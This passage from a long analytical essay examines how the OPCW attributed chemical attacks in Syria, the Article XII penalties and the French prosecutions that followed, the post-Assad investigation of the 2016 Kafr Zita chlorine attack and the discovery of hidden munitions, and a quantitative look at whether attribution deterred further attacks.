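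The dissenters' case has a larger gap, however, because staging alone would not explain the 43 named dead. Rebels would have had to kill these people in some other way, or collect that many bodies from elsewhere during a bombardment and arrange them in the building. Neither the former inspectors nor the Syrian government produced specific evidence of either. The Team's account explains the deaths, the chlorine and the cylinders together, and is more convincing. It is less certain than the finding on the 30 March attack at Ltamenah, where the OPCW holds bomb parts with traces of sarin sealed inside them.

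## Penalties that followed the findings, 2020 to 2024

The Team published its first report, on Ltamenah, on 8 April 2020. Three months later the OPCW's members began to act on it under Article XII of the Convention. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, states had never invoked the article's penalties in the Convention's 24-year history.

### What Article XII allows

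Only the Conference of the States Parties can impose or recommend penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII* gives it three options:

- It may restrict or suspend a member's rights and privileges if the Executive Council has asked that member to correct a problem by a set date and the member has failed to do so.
- It may recommend collective measures to the other members if banned activities could seriously damage the treaty's object and purpose.
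- In cases of particular gravity, it must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each penalty has its own threshold, so the Conference could recommend trade restrictions or go to the UN without first suspending a member state. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria's Chemical Weapons Program* instead describes the penalties as a series of steps that ends in referral to the UN.

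The article does not include fines or expulsion, and the Conference cannot order an embargo. Suspension is the only penalty it can carry out by itself. Collective measures depend on what each government chooses to do, and a referral goes to the Security Council, where Russia had already vetoed sanctions in 2017.

### The 90-day demand

On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council adopted a decision that France had introduced. Only Russia, China and Iran voted against it, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Under the Council's two-thirds rule, at least 28 members must have voted in favour.

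The OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) lists what the Council wanted from Syria within 90 days. Syria had to declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, all the chemical weapons it still held (including sarin, sarin precursors and any chlorine intended for use as a weapon), and its production sites. It also had to resolve every outstanding question about the declaration it had made on joining the Convention. The Arms Control Association noted that the Secretariat would also inspect the Sha'irat and Hama airbases twice a year.

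Arias wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July to explain these obligations and offer help. He had received no reply by 14 October, when he reported that Syria had met none of the demands.

To meet the demand about Ltamenah, Syria would have had to say where it had stored the sarin, and so admit that the sarin was its own. The demand about its original declaration, however, did not depend on the Team. Two days before the Council voted, Arias had told its members that the Secretariat still could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. A government that distrusted the Team's methods therefore still had grounds for thinking that Syria was breaking the treaty.

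### The suspension of April 2021

On 21 April 2021, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to DW. Members had left the question for the second half of the annual session, which the pandemic had split in two. France led the 46 sponsors of the proposal. Quinn and Masterson (2021) note in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that this was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights since its creation in 1997.

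This penalty was based directly on the Team's work. In the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Conference condemned the three Ltamenah attacks and repeated the Team's details of the aircraft, the bases and, for the sarin attacks, the brigade. It also recalled the Mechanism's findings but did not mention Saraqib, although the Team had attributed that attack to the Syrian air force nine days earlier. The Council had asked Syria to account only for Ltamenah, so Syria had defaulted on that case.

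The Conference also drew the legal conclusion that the Team had left to it, expressing concern about situations that "contravene the provisions of the Convention". It repeated its 2018 inference that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons.

Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, and its right to stand for election to the Council or hold any OPCW office. It remained a member with all its obligations and kept its right to attend meetings of the Conference and speak. JURIST's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) reported that observers largely regarded the vote to suspend these rights as symbolic. In practical terms they were right, because Syria's side had lost the 2018 vote on attribution by 58 votes and this one by 72, so Syria's own vote would not have changed either result.

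Syria would regain its suspended rights only after the Director-General reported that the country had met all the demands of July 2020. The government that replaced Assad's inherited this condition.

Russia told the Security Council that the Western states had violated the Convention's norms and the OPCW's long practice of consensus, according to a United Nations meeting summary. The rules did not require consensus, but the 34 abstentions were again a sign of unease. If abstentions had counted as votes, the proposal would have won 64 per cent and failed, as the 2018 decision would have. But only 15 states voted against it, down from 24 in 2018. Some governments may have found it harder to vote against a detailed report than against the idea of writing one.

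The suspension did not make Syria cooperate. In December 2021 a UN official told the Security Council that the OPCW had still not received the declarations (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2021). Syria also had not answered questions about the two chlorine cylinders from Douma, which had been moved without authorisation and were later destroyed.

### The export measures of November 2023

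On 30 November 2023 the Conference used the other two options. The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to ClickOrlando's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote to keep Syria from getting* (2023). The OPCW (2023) said that 48 countries had proposed the decision and that it was the Conference's first attempt to use its power to recommend collective measures.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use and the Threat of Future Use* (2023) cites three reports by the Mechanism and three by the Team, so this decision too relied on both bodies. The Conference recommended that members stop the supply to Syria of the chemical precursors, manufacturing equipment and technology on a 2006 UN list. It also recommended other suitable controls on chemicals in the Convention's schedules and on possible means of delivery. The Director-General would report every year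 on what he knew of transfers of scheduled chemicals to Syria and to any other member that the OPCW identified as a perpetrator in future.

The Conference also sent its decision to the UN as a case of particular gravity and urged the General Assembly and the Security Council to act. This returned the matter to the Security Council, whose deadlock had led the OPCW to take on the work of identifying the perpetrators.

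Syria's foreign ministry rejected the decision and said it reflected "Western hatred towards developing countries", according to SpaceWar's *Damascus 'rejects' watchdog vote curbing chemical exports to Syria* (2023). The measures probably had little effect on Syria. They were recommendations that each member would apply under its own laws, and a friendly supplier could ignore them. Controls on scheduled chemicals also do not cover chlorine, which Syrian forces had used in most of the attacks attributed to them. The measures came late, more than five years after the most recent attack that the Team had attributed to Syria and about a year before Assad lost power.

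### What Syria had gained by then

By the time the OPCW imposed any penalty, the government had won the battles in which it used chemical weapons. The rebel offensive supplied from Ltamenah failed, and government forces took the village in August 2019. They secured Saraqib in March 2020. Within days of the attack on Douma, the rebels there agreed to leave. When the Team published its first report, Assad's government controlled all three places.

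How much the chemicals contributed is uncertain, because the army also had artillery, ordinary bombs and Russian air support. They most likely had a direct effect in Douma, where the rebels gave in quickly, but the town was already surrounded and close to falling. The little-noticed sarin attack of 24 March 2017 probably had much less effect.

Even a modest advantage in any of these battles was worth more to the government than the rights the OPCW suspended. The Conference could not make the government give back a town it had captured, and the suspended rights had never helped Syria win a vote on chemical weapons.

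### Sanctions, shared lists and evidence

Governments could punish individuals without waiting for the OPCW or the Security Council. In January 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned 18 Syrian officials in response to the Mechanism's findings on chlorine. The Mechanism had blamed government forces without publicly naming any officer, so the Treasury must have used other information to choose the individuals.

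Less than three weeks after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the Treasury sanctioned 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state agency that developed Syria's chemical weapons. In July 2017 the European Union added 16 Syrian officers and scientists to its own sanctions list for their part in developing and using chemical weapons. Both acted before the Mechanism's report on the attack came out in October. Britain applied the EU's measures until the end of 2020 and has run its own sanctions since.

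These sanctions freeze any assets the person holds in the countries that imposed them, and the EU also bars people on its list from entering. They probably had little effect on a Syrian general with no money or family in the West.

France launched the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons in January 2018, two months after the Mechanism's mandate lapsed. Its members promise to preserve and share evidence, and they publish the names of people they have sanctioned. In a statement that the OPCW (2021) circulated, the EU cited the Partnership as part of its effort to hold perpetrators to account. The Partnership does not attribute attacks itself, so the reliability of its list depends on the national decisions to sanction those people.

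The OPCW passes its evidence to prosecutors mainly through the IIIM, the UN body that compiles case files. The two have signed a memorandum of understanding. In 2023 the Conference recommended that members support the IIIM and help each other's criminal investigations as much as they can.

A prosecutor needs stronger proof than the Team's conclusions, so the samples, interview records and flight data behind them are more useful, as are the names missing from the public reports. But the best-known prosecution over chemical attacks in Syria concerns an attack that neither the Mechanism nor the Team had the power to attribute.

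### The French case against Assad

On 4 March 2021 a French-Syrian woman and an association filed a criminal complaint in France. She said that chemical attacks had targeted her and her family in Douma on 5 August 2013 and outside the town on 21 August, the day of the Ghouta attack. The Times of Israel's *Assad-era Syrian general taken into custody in France* (2026) names the Syrian Centre for Media and Freedom of Expression, the Open Society Justice Initiative and the Syrian Archive as the organisations behind the complaint.

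French investigating judges opened a case that April. According to the Cour de cassation's *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025), their investigation established that Syrian military units had carried out both attacks with sarin, and that the use of chemical weapons depended on a chain of command under the president's direct orders. The ruling does not mention the Mechanism or the Team, neither of which had traced any attack to the president's orders.

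On 13 November 2023 the judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad for complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes. They also issued warrants for his brother Maher, who commanded the army's Fourth Division, and for two generals connected with the research centre, Ghassan Abbas and Bassam al-Hassan.

France's anti-terrorism prosecutor challenged the warrant for Assad. Under international custom, a sitting head of state has personal immunity, which stops foreign courts from prosecuting him for anything he does, officially or privately. But a Paris appeal court upheld the warrant on 26 June 2024. It held that gassing his own population was not part of a president's normal functions, so Assad's immunity did not apply. It added that Syria would never prosecute him for these crimes and that no international court had jurisdiction.

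The case then went to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. *Hearing of the Plenary Assembly of the Cour de cassation* (Sulzer and Witt, 2025) summarises the arguments made on 4 July 2025. Paul Mathonnet, for the victims and organisations, responded to the fear that states would use such prosecutions as a political weapon by pointing out that an international commission of inquiry, and not only French judges, had documented the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons. International attribution was therefore useful in a national court, though neither the Mechanism nor the Team could have supplied it for Ghouta.

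Rémi Heitz, the court's prosecutor general, rejected the appeal court's reasoning but wanted to keep the warrant because France had stopped recognising Assad as Syria's legitimate leader in 2012. In his view, Assad therefore no longer had a head of state's immunity. He cited an American court that had refused immunity to General Noriega of Panama on similar grounds.

The Cour de cassation annulled the warrant on 25 July. It found that international custom contains no exception to a sitting head of state's immunity, even for crimes against humanity. It also rejected the argument about recognition, because accepting it would let any government expose a foreign leader to prosecution by withdrawing recognition. The Security Council had called in 2013 for those responsible for chemical attacks to be held accountable, but the judges held that the Council's resolutions had no effect on immunity.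 They noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not deal with immunity.

The concern about recognition is persuasive, since many governments would like to have that power over their enemies. But as a result, a finding against the Syrian state, however solid, could not expose its president to prosecution in France while he remained in office. Even if the Team had published his name, he still could not have been prosecuted there during that time.

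Assad lost that protection when he fled in December 2024, but the court held that a warrant's validity depends on the situation on the day it is issued. It also held that a judge could issue a new warrant now that he was out of office. A former leader can still claim functional immunity, which covers official acts, but in a separate ruling the same day the court decided that this immunity does not apply to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

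The investigating judges signed a new warrant four days later, on 29 July 2025, according to Euronews' *بتهم جرائم حرب.. بشار الأسد تحت الملاحقة القضائية في فرنسا للمرة الثالثة* (2025). Two other French warrants for Assad concern the 2017 bombing of homes in Daraa and a 2012 attack on a press centre in Homs that killed the journalists Marie Colvin and Rémi Ochlik. Assad lives in Russia, so any French trial would probably take place without him.

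### The first suspect in French custody

Bassam al-Hassan had been the link between Assad's office and the Scientific Studies and Research Centre. Lebanese authorities arrested him in Beirut on 18 November 2026 and handed him to French police on 2 December. France charged him the next day with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes over the August 2013 attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026). The charge does not guarantee a trial, and he has not commented publicly on the allegations.

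Hassan was already under American and EU sanctions, and the French warrant for him was three years old. CNN had found him in a Beirut apartment in 2025. In October 2026 the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR reported that an arrangement involving US authorities had let him stay in Lebanon because he was willing to provide information, including about Austin Tice, an American journalist who disappeared in Syria in 2012. If that is true, his knowledge of another case protected him for a time from prosecution over the chemical attacks.

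### The verdict in Damascus

On 11 August 2026 a criminal court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death in absentia for crimes other than the chemical attacks. The Paris appeal court had assumed in 2024 that Syria would never try him for those attacks. *Syrian court sentences ex-president Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia* (Demir, 2026) lists the convictions as premeditated murder, torture, arbitrary detention and crimes against humanity. The judge said that witness testimony had established Assad's role as "the highest decision-maker".

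The trial centred on the repression of protests in the southern city of Daraa in 2011, according to Xinhua's *Syrian court sentences former President Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia* (2026). The court sentenced nine former officials to death. ABC News' *Former Syrian President Assad sentenced to death in absentia* (2026) reports that they included Maher al-Assad, also in absentia, and Bashar al-Assad's cousin Atef Najib, who had run political security in Daraa and was present in court. The events in Daraa took place more than a year before the first reported chemical attack, and the court did not need the OPCW's findings to reach its verdict.

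## Investigation after the fall of Assad, December 2024 to 2026

When Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, the Team had been working for nine months on a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zita in October 2016. It had asked his government for information in June 2024 and received no answer. The day after he left, the OPCW reminded Syria that the Convention still applied to it, whoever governed the country.

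Ahmad al-Sharaa, the former insurgent who had led the offensive against Assad, became president. On 8 February 2025 he met Fernando Arias in Damascus and promised full support and unrestricted access for the OPCW's investigators. Arias brought the first member of the Team to enter Syria since the Team began work in 2019.

It took the Team months to get anything it could use. In May 2025 its coordinator sent Syria a list of questions about Kafr Zita. Team members met Syrian officials on a visit from 11 to 18 June. On a second visit, from 17 to 22 September, the officials handed over information and original documents for the first time, according to the Team's fifth report. Arias had by then reorganised the work, and since June 2025 a new Office of Special Missions has run the Team's investigations, those of the Fact-Finding Mission and the checks on Syria's declaration.

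### The attack on Kafr Zita

The Mechanism had failed to attribute two incidents at Kafr Zita in April 2014. The Team's fifth report, dated 21 January 2026, covers a later attack there, on 1 October 2016. About 15 rebel groups had been pushing towards the city of Hama since late August, hoping to draw government troops away from the siege of Aleppo. In September they held villages within 13 km of Hama airbase.

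Between 7 and 7.40 p.m., flight spotters warned that a helicopter was approaching. People in Wadi al-Aanz, a valley outside the town where fighters used caves as command posts, heard it overhead, then an impact without the loud explosion of an ordinary barrel bomb. A yellow gas cylinder had struck the top of a cave about 300 metres from an underground hospital and tumbled down the slope. The Team identified at least 62 people with symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure. At least 35 of them received hospital treatment, and nobody died. Air strikes hit the hospital the next day.

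The Team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, over half of which the Fact-Finding Mission had collected earlier. At least 14 witnesses described a dark yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, but the Team put sunset at 6.16 p.m., at least 44 minutes before the attack. The attack time is probably right, since 18 witnesses confirmed it and the first social media alert appeared at 7.17 p.m. The witnesses may have meant the last light of dusk. The Team should still have addressed the discrepancy, because someone could cite it as a sign that witnesses were coached.

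### Evidence from the cylinder

The Fact-Finding Mission had received the cylinder in April 2017, six months after the attack, and the OPCW had kept it since. A munitions specialist matched it to photographs from the morning after the attack. Stamps on the cylinder showed that a Chinese company had made it in 2001 to hold 160 kg of chlorine. In October 2024 the Team took 12 samples of rust, paint and brass from the cylinder and considered them alongside one sample from the Fact-Finding Mission.

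Rust on the cylinder's neck contained about seven times as much chloride as rust on its body. The Team also commissioned research to find a chemical trace that chlorine leaves in paint. Chlorine reacts with fatty acids in this type of paint to form a compound called DCOA, and paint near the neck had 21 times as much of it as paint on the body. Both results suggest that chlorine escaped from the top. But bleach can also produce DCOA, so the paint result did not rule out that someone had doctored the cylinder.

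The brass stub of the broken valve was more useful. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas strips the zinc from its surface, leaving a red-brown layer of copper. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show this colour on the valve. Laboratory analysis found around 95 per cent copper at the surface, compared with 62 per cent in the metal underneath. In experiments, chlorine gas turned similar brass red-brown within half an hour. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid only browned it slightly in a day.

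The colour also indicated roughly when the cylinder had released its gas, because a pale layer of corrosion later covers the copper. On the cylinder from the 2018 Saraqib attack, the red-brown was visible within 12 hours and had gone by the time inspectors photographed the cylinder 14 days later. The Team concluded that the Kafr Zita cylinder had released its gas recently and that nobody had brought it from an older attack. A comparison with one other cylinder, photographed twice, cannot establish exactly how many days had passed, and it rules out a cylinder used months earlier much more firmly than one used the previous week. However, the Team knew of no other reported cylinder attack nearby at the right time.

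The chemical evidence could not show how the cylinder had reached the valley, because someone opening a full cylinder on the ground might have left similar traces. The Team therefore examined the damage.

The cylinder's nose had bulged, as happens when a container full of liquid hits the ground at speed. An expert simulated the impact and found that, to cause this damage, the cylinder must have hit at about 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the slope. There were no tall buildings nearby, and the valley was at most 30 metres deep, so a fall from its edge would have reached only about 24 metres per second. The Fact-Finding Mission had found no explosive residue on the metal, and the cylinder was too big for any known rocket or gun in the war.

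A second expert then simulated more than 40,000 drops from different heights and speeds. Three kinds of drop matched the damage:

- from a slow helicopter, at about 10 metres per second, more than 800 metres up;
- from a helicopter near its top speed of 70 metres per second, more than 550 metres up;
- from an aeroplane at about 110 metres per second, no more than 150 metres up.

The Team rejected the possibility that an aeroplane was used. It would have had to fly very low and slowly to deliver one cylinder, on a course that did not match witnesses' accounts, and 20 witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. The simulations all depended on the first expert's estimate of the speed and angle of impact, so their number adds less support than it seems to. But a drop from the side of the valley would be possible only if that estimate were off by a very wide margin.

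### A munition nobody had seen before

Photographs from 2 October show a metal fin and part of a steel strap near the point of impact. The Team's specialists reconstructed a crude cradle with three fins, which would have kept the cylinder falling nose first so that it burst on landing. They inferred from the dent in its head that the cylinder also had a steel nose cap.

The Team knew of no earlier attack with a gas cylinder in a cradle of this kind. Syrian forces later used essentially the same design at Ltamenah on 25 March 2017, at Saraqib and at Douma. Rebels trying to incriminate the government in October 2016 would presumably have copied a weapon it was already known to use. To make this one, they would have had to guess the design that the government's air force would drop over the next 18 months.

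This is a better argument than the Team's earlier suggestion that competent forgers would have arranged a proper chain of custody. It relies on photographs that the Team had authenticated and that were taken before any of the later attacks. Someone who believes rebels staged all four incidents could reply that the same people reused the same design. They would then have to explain how those people reproduced the damage of a fall from hundreds of metres, without explosives, in a valley with nothing high enough to drop a cylinder from.

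### Tracing the helicopter

The Team judged that the helicopter was an Mi-8/17, one of the few types in Syria with room to carry such a munition and push it out by hand. It listed 13 airfields within range. Opposition forces held six of them and had no crewed aircraft. The Team also ruled out Aleppo airport, which was more than 100 km from Kafr Zita and too close to the front line. Satellite images from August to October 2016 showed Mi-8/17s at only four of the remaining six: Humaymim, Sha'irat, T4 and Hama.

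The investigators could not get further by elimination alone. They chose Hama, 34 km from the town, based on statements from witnesses, including at least five spotters, and advice from former pilots and military experts. The spotter network around Hama was new and not yet fully working. The Team also had recordings said to be of the pilot talking to the control tower at Hama, but could not verify them.

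Russia also flew Mi-8/17 helicopters in Syria, and its aircraft were bombing the same area, but the Team found no information linking a Russian helicopter to the attack. The Team relied mainly on the pattern of similar attacks by Syrian helicopters. That pattern makes Syrian responsibility much more likely, but it is less direct than the aircraft evidence for Ltamenah, where only Syria flew the type of jet involved.

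The Mi-8/17s at Hama belonged to the 255th Squadron of the 63rd Helicopter Brigade. The Team identified the squadron's commander, whereas in 2016 the Mechanism had not managed to identify the commanders of the brigade's squadrons. The Team concluded that the air force had put several of these helicopters under the Tiger Forces, who were leading the defence of Hama, and that their colonel controlled the helicopter that attacked Kafr Zita.

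### What the new access added

Very little of this evidence came from the new government. The OPCW already held the cylinder, and the Team had taken its samples more than a month before Assad fell. The photographs dated from 2016. The Team did not need Syria's permission to use satellite images or consult outside experts.

The only Syrian document that the Team described in any detail was a set of flight records for Hama airbase on the day of the attack, which was among the papers handed over in September 2025. The records listed no Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. The Team's experts replied that leaving a chemical mission out of the official records would fit the secrecy with which Syria treated such flights. That is plausible, but it means that the records could have confirmed the finding and could hardly have counted against it. The Team did publish the result, which should slightly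 lower confidence in the finding about Hama.

The documents may have helped more in establishing the chain of command. The Team cited "primary documentation" and at least one witness for the Tiger Forces' control of the helicopters, but did not identify the documents.

The fifth report was equally vague about the source of its most important new finding. According to information the Team had obtained, the army's General Command had delegated authority over chlorine use to operational commanders by October 2016. Requests for the weapons went through the head of Air Force Intelligence to the units that arranged delivery and loading. In its first report, the Team had said only that Assad might have delegated his authority. The fifth report does not show that this information came from the new access.

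The Team still could not establish who ordered the Kafr Zita attack. It had found no sign of a rogue unit, and it stressed that delegating authority does not relieve the higher command of responsibility. But if field commanders could decide for themselves, the president may never have ordered this attack. In that case, a prosecutor would need evidence of the original delegation rather than of a presidential order. The French judges' account of direct presidential orders does not contradict this, because it concerned the use of sarin three years earlier.

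The Team did not visit Kafr Zita either. It had permission after December 2024, but security and logistical problems kept it away until the investigation ended. Its experts thought a visit would have added little after so many years of damage. They were probably right, though the lack of a visit is an awkward gap in the first investigation for which Syria had granted access. Other OPCW inspectors did reach the site of a different alleged attack, near Aleppo, in December 2025 and collected samples there, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

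### The weapons Assad's government had hidden

The new access helped much more in establishing what Syria had concealed. Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons sites. In January 2026, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported more than 100 other suspected locations. Since March 2025, inspectors had visited 15 of these and four declared sites, and collected over 6,000 documents. Samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent. Nineteen of the questions inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 remained open.

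Goodwill alone was not enough for the search, because some sites were dangerous to enter and Syria lacked equipment and trained staff. The authorities had made available 11 of the 23 people whom the OPCW wanted to interview. Israel had bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, saying that it wanted to keep them from radicals. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, says in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) that these strikes complicated the search. The OPCW also had to evacuate its team on 17 March 2026 because of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran.

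Inspectors had returned by early May and this time found munitions. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) quotes the OPCW's monthly report, which lists dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several sites in the northern coastal and central regions. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, an opinion article by Abdulghany on the website of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, puts the total at more than 70 munitions and says the chemicals included sarin precursors and hexamine. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013.

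Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. He is very probably right, because a government could hardly overlook dozens of bombs and rockets at several sites. The discovery also weakens an old objection to the sarin findings. For Ltamenah, the Team had to assume that Syria still had chemical bombs in 2017, although the government claimed that none were left. Inspectors now had proof that it had kept undeclared chemical munitions. This does not establish who dropped a particular bomb, and it is irrelevant to the chlorine attacks, which required no secret stockpile. Abdulghany says prosecutors still lack evidence linking the programme to the senior officials who authorised attacks. He hopes the new documents will supply it.

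Destroying the weapons could also destroy evidence. In October 2025 the Executive Council had approved a faster procedure for destroying remnants where inspectors found them (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025). The OPCW and Syria then worked on arrangements to preserve evidence of past attacks. In July 2026 the Council approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stock at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus.

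Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such effort since 2014. According to Ibrahim's article for Syria's state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026), Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, reported the destruction to the Conference on 24 November. If Abdulghany's total is right, about 30 munitions from the May discovery were not among the 42. Dallafior added that in early November a team had identified what it believed was equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, so the search was still turning up new material about 20 months after the site visits began.

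Syria's declaration may never be complete. Katoub told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect it ever to be 100 per cent accurate.

### How Syria got its vote back

Katoub's doubt exposed a problem with the April 2021 penalty. Syria could recover its rights only after meeting all the demands of July 2020, including a full account of its chemical weapons. In January 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had not fully met any of them. On those terms, the new government might have remained without a vote indefinitely because of what its predecessor had hidden.

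On 28 November 2025, the Conference changed the terms for restoring Syria's rights and privileges. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) authorised the Executive Council to restore them after taking account of "any progress made". The Conference added that the decision set no precedent.

The OPCW Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) that 66 other states co-sponsored the Qatari draft. The Council adopted it by consensus, according to DW, after eight years of divided votes on Syria. The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall.

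Syria had its vote back more than four months before the Conference met in November 2026, but it remains under special scrutiny. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the Council said in July it would keep monitoring Syria's progress. Dallafior told the Conference in November that she still aimed to normalise the way the OPCW handles Syria and was working on plans for this with the Syrian government.

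Restoring Syria's vote early was reasonable, because the suspension was meant to make a government cooperate and this one was already cooperating. The Council did give up some leverage before Syria had finished its declaration, but the vote never gave it much, because Syria had larger reasons to help. The day before the Council's decision, the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to AP (2026), and Abdulghany thinks the government is cooperating partly to ease sanctions and secure money for reconstruction.

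### The cases still to come

The Team has now attributed six attacks to Assad's forces and one, at Marea in September 2015, to Islamic State. The OPCW said in January 2026 that it would issue further reports "in due course". In March it said it had made progress in identifying the perpetrators of several other attacks, but it gave no dates.

In December 2025 it had asked Syria for information about the three incidents left from the Team's original list of nine, two at Al-Tamanah and one at Kafr Zita in 2014. The Mechanism had left all three undecided. Syrian military records may offer the best chance of resolving them, if they are more complete than the flight records from Hama.

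The list could also grow, because the OPCW is preparing a fact-finding report on five allegations that cover 16 incidents. It has asked Syria for military logs, daily reports and flight records that might be relevant. If it finds that someone probably used chemical weapons in any of these incidents, investigators can go on to identify who did it.

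## Whether attribution changed Syrian behaviour

While the Mechanism was still operating, the Arms Control Association urged the Security Council to extend its mandate to help deter further barrel bomb attacks. By the time Assad fled in December 2024, the Mechanism and the Team had attributed nine attacks to his forces, and monitors had recorded no new chemical attack for five and a half years. The dates of the attacks give only weak support for crediting the investigators with this change.

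### What deterrence by naming requires

An attacker has reason to fear attribution if he expects investigators to name him, expects someone to punish him because of it, and expects the punishment soon enough to care. As a simple product, attribution deters an attack when

N × P × D × C > B

- N is the chance that investigators will name the attacker.
- P is the chance of punishment once they have named him.
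- D is the weight he gives to a delayed punishment, from 1 (immediate) down to 0 (too distant to matter).
- C is what the punishment would cost him.
- B is what he expects to gain from the attack.

Because the terms multiply, one very low value makes the whole threat weak. If N is one in ten, P is one in two and the delay halves the punishment's weight, the punishment has to hurt 40 times as much as the attack helps.

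The product leaves out punishments that do not depend on a formal finding. If a government fires missiles based on its own intelligence, that is a separate deterrent that should not be credited to the investigators.

N and P are expectations, so a new investigative body could deter attacks before it published anything, and could lose that effect once its findings brought no penalty. In Syria, a commander who used chlorine might win a battle, while the most likely penalty, such as losing the right to vote at the OPCW, fell on the state rather than on him.

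### Three ways of counting attacks

The largest dataset comes from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi). *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018. It accepted 336, and attributed 98 per cent of those attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State. By May 2020 GPPi had accepted 349 of 519 reports.

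Lütkefend and Schneider (2020, *Methodology*) grade each report from 0 to 3. Grade 1 requires at least one primary source, such as a medical charity that treated the victims, or two secondary sources, such as press reports. Grade 3 requires confirmation by an official international investigation, three primary sources, or two primary and two secondary sources.

The dataset attributes attacks without a separate investigation of each perpetrator. If no official body or primary source had attributed an attack, the dataset classifies it by type, mainly according to the munition, and assigns it to whoever carried out a well-investigated attack of the same type. This is reasonable for chlorine bombs dropped from helicopters, because no rebel group is known to have flown helicopters. But it is a looser test than the Mechanism applied. For example, the dataset gives its top grade to an attack on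 Al-Tamanah on 29 April 2014, although the Mechanism could not establish whether anyone had used chemicals there.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), a monitoring group founded in 2011, counts fewer attacks. Its *Between Pain and Agony* (2024) lists 217 attacks by the government and five by Islamic State. SNHR's researchers contact survivors and witnesses and check photographs and videos, but SNHR (2018) acknowledges that they could not analyse soil or blood.

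Human Rights Watch (2018) combined its own research with six other sources, including the Mechanism, the UN Commission of Inquiry and the open-source investigators at Bellingcat. It included only attacks that at least one of the seven sources had confirmed, and it did not recheck most of them itself.

These counts are not independent, since GPPi draws on SNHR and Human Rights Watch. They also rely heavily on evidence from people in opposition-held areas, some of which was wrong. Al-Khatib found in *The CL2 Before the Storm* that one supposed remnant of a chlorine bomb in Aleppo was part of an ordinary Smerch rocket.

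Other attacks are probably missing from the record. GPPi suspects that government forces repeatedly used chemical weapons in areas held by Islamic State in 2016 and 2017, where few people could report them. Reporting from the rest of the country improved as medical workers and rescuers gained experience. Some of the rise in recorded attacks between 2013 and 2014 may therefore reflect better reporting, but a later fall is more likely to be real.

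### Attack rates before and after the Mechanism

SNHR publishes a running total of attacks since each Security Council resolution, so subtracting one total from another gives the number in each period. GPPi's annex gives the date of every attack. The table counts only the attacks that each source blames on the government, with the monthly rate in brackets.

| Period | SNHR | GPPi, all grades | GPPi, top grade |
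|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 to resolution 2118, 27 September 2013 | 33 (3.6) | 37 (4.1) | 6 (0.7) |
| To the chlorine resolution, 6 March 2015 | 69 (4.0) | 94 (5.4) | 27 (1.6) |
| To the creation of the Mechanism, 7 August 2015 | 56 (11.1) | 79 (15.6) | 38 (7.5) |
| To the end of the Mechanism, 17 November 2017 | about 52 (1.9) | 95 (3.5) | 32 (1.2) |
| To the Douma attack, 7 April 2018 | about 6 (1.3) | 23 (5.0) | 4 (0.9) |

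SNHR has added only one attack since Douma, so its total for the 24 months after the Mechanism ended is about seven.

By every count, the rate of attacks fell by more than three-quarters after the Security Council created the Mechanism on 7 August 2015, but it was already falling before then. GPPi's annex lists 30 government attacks in May 2015, 10 in June and 7 in July.

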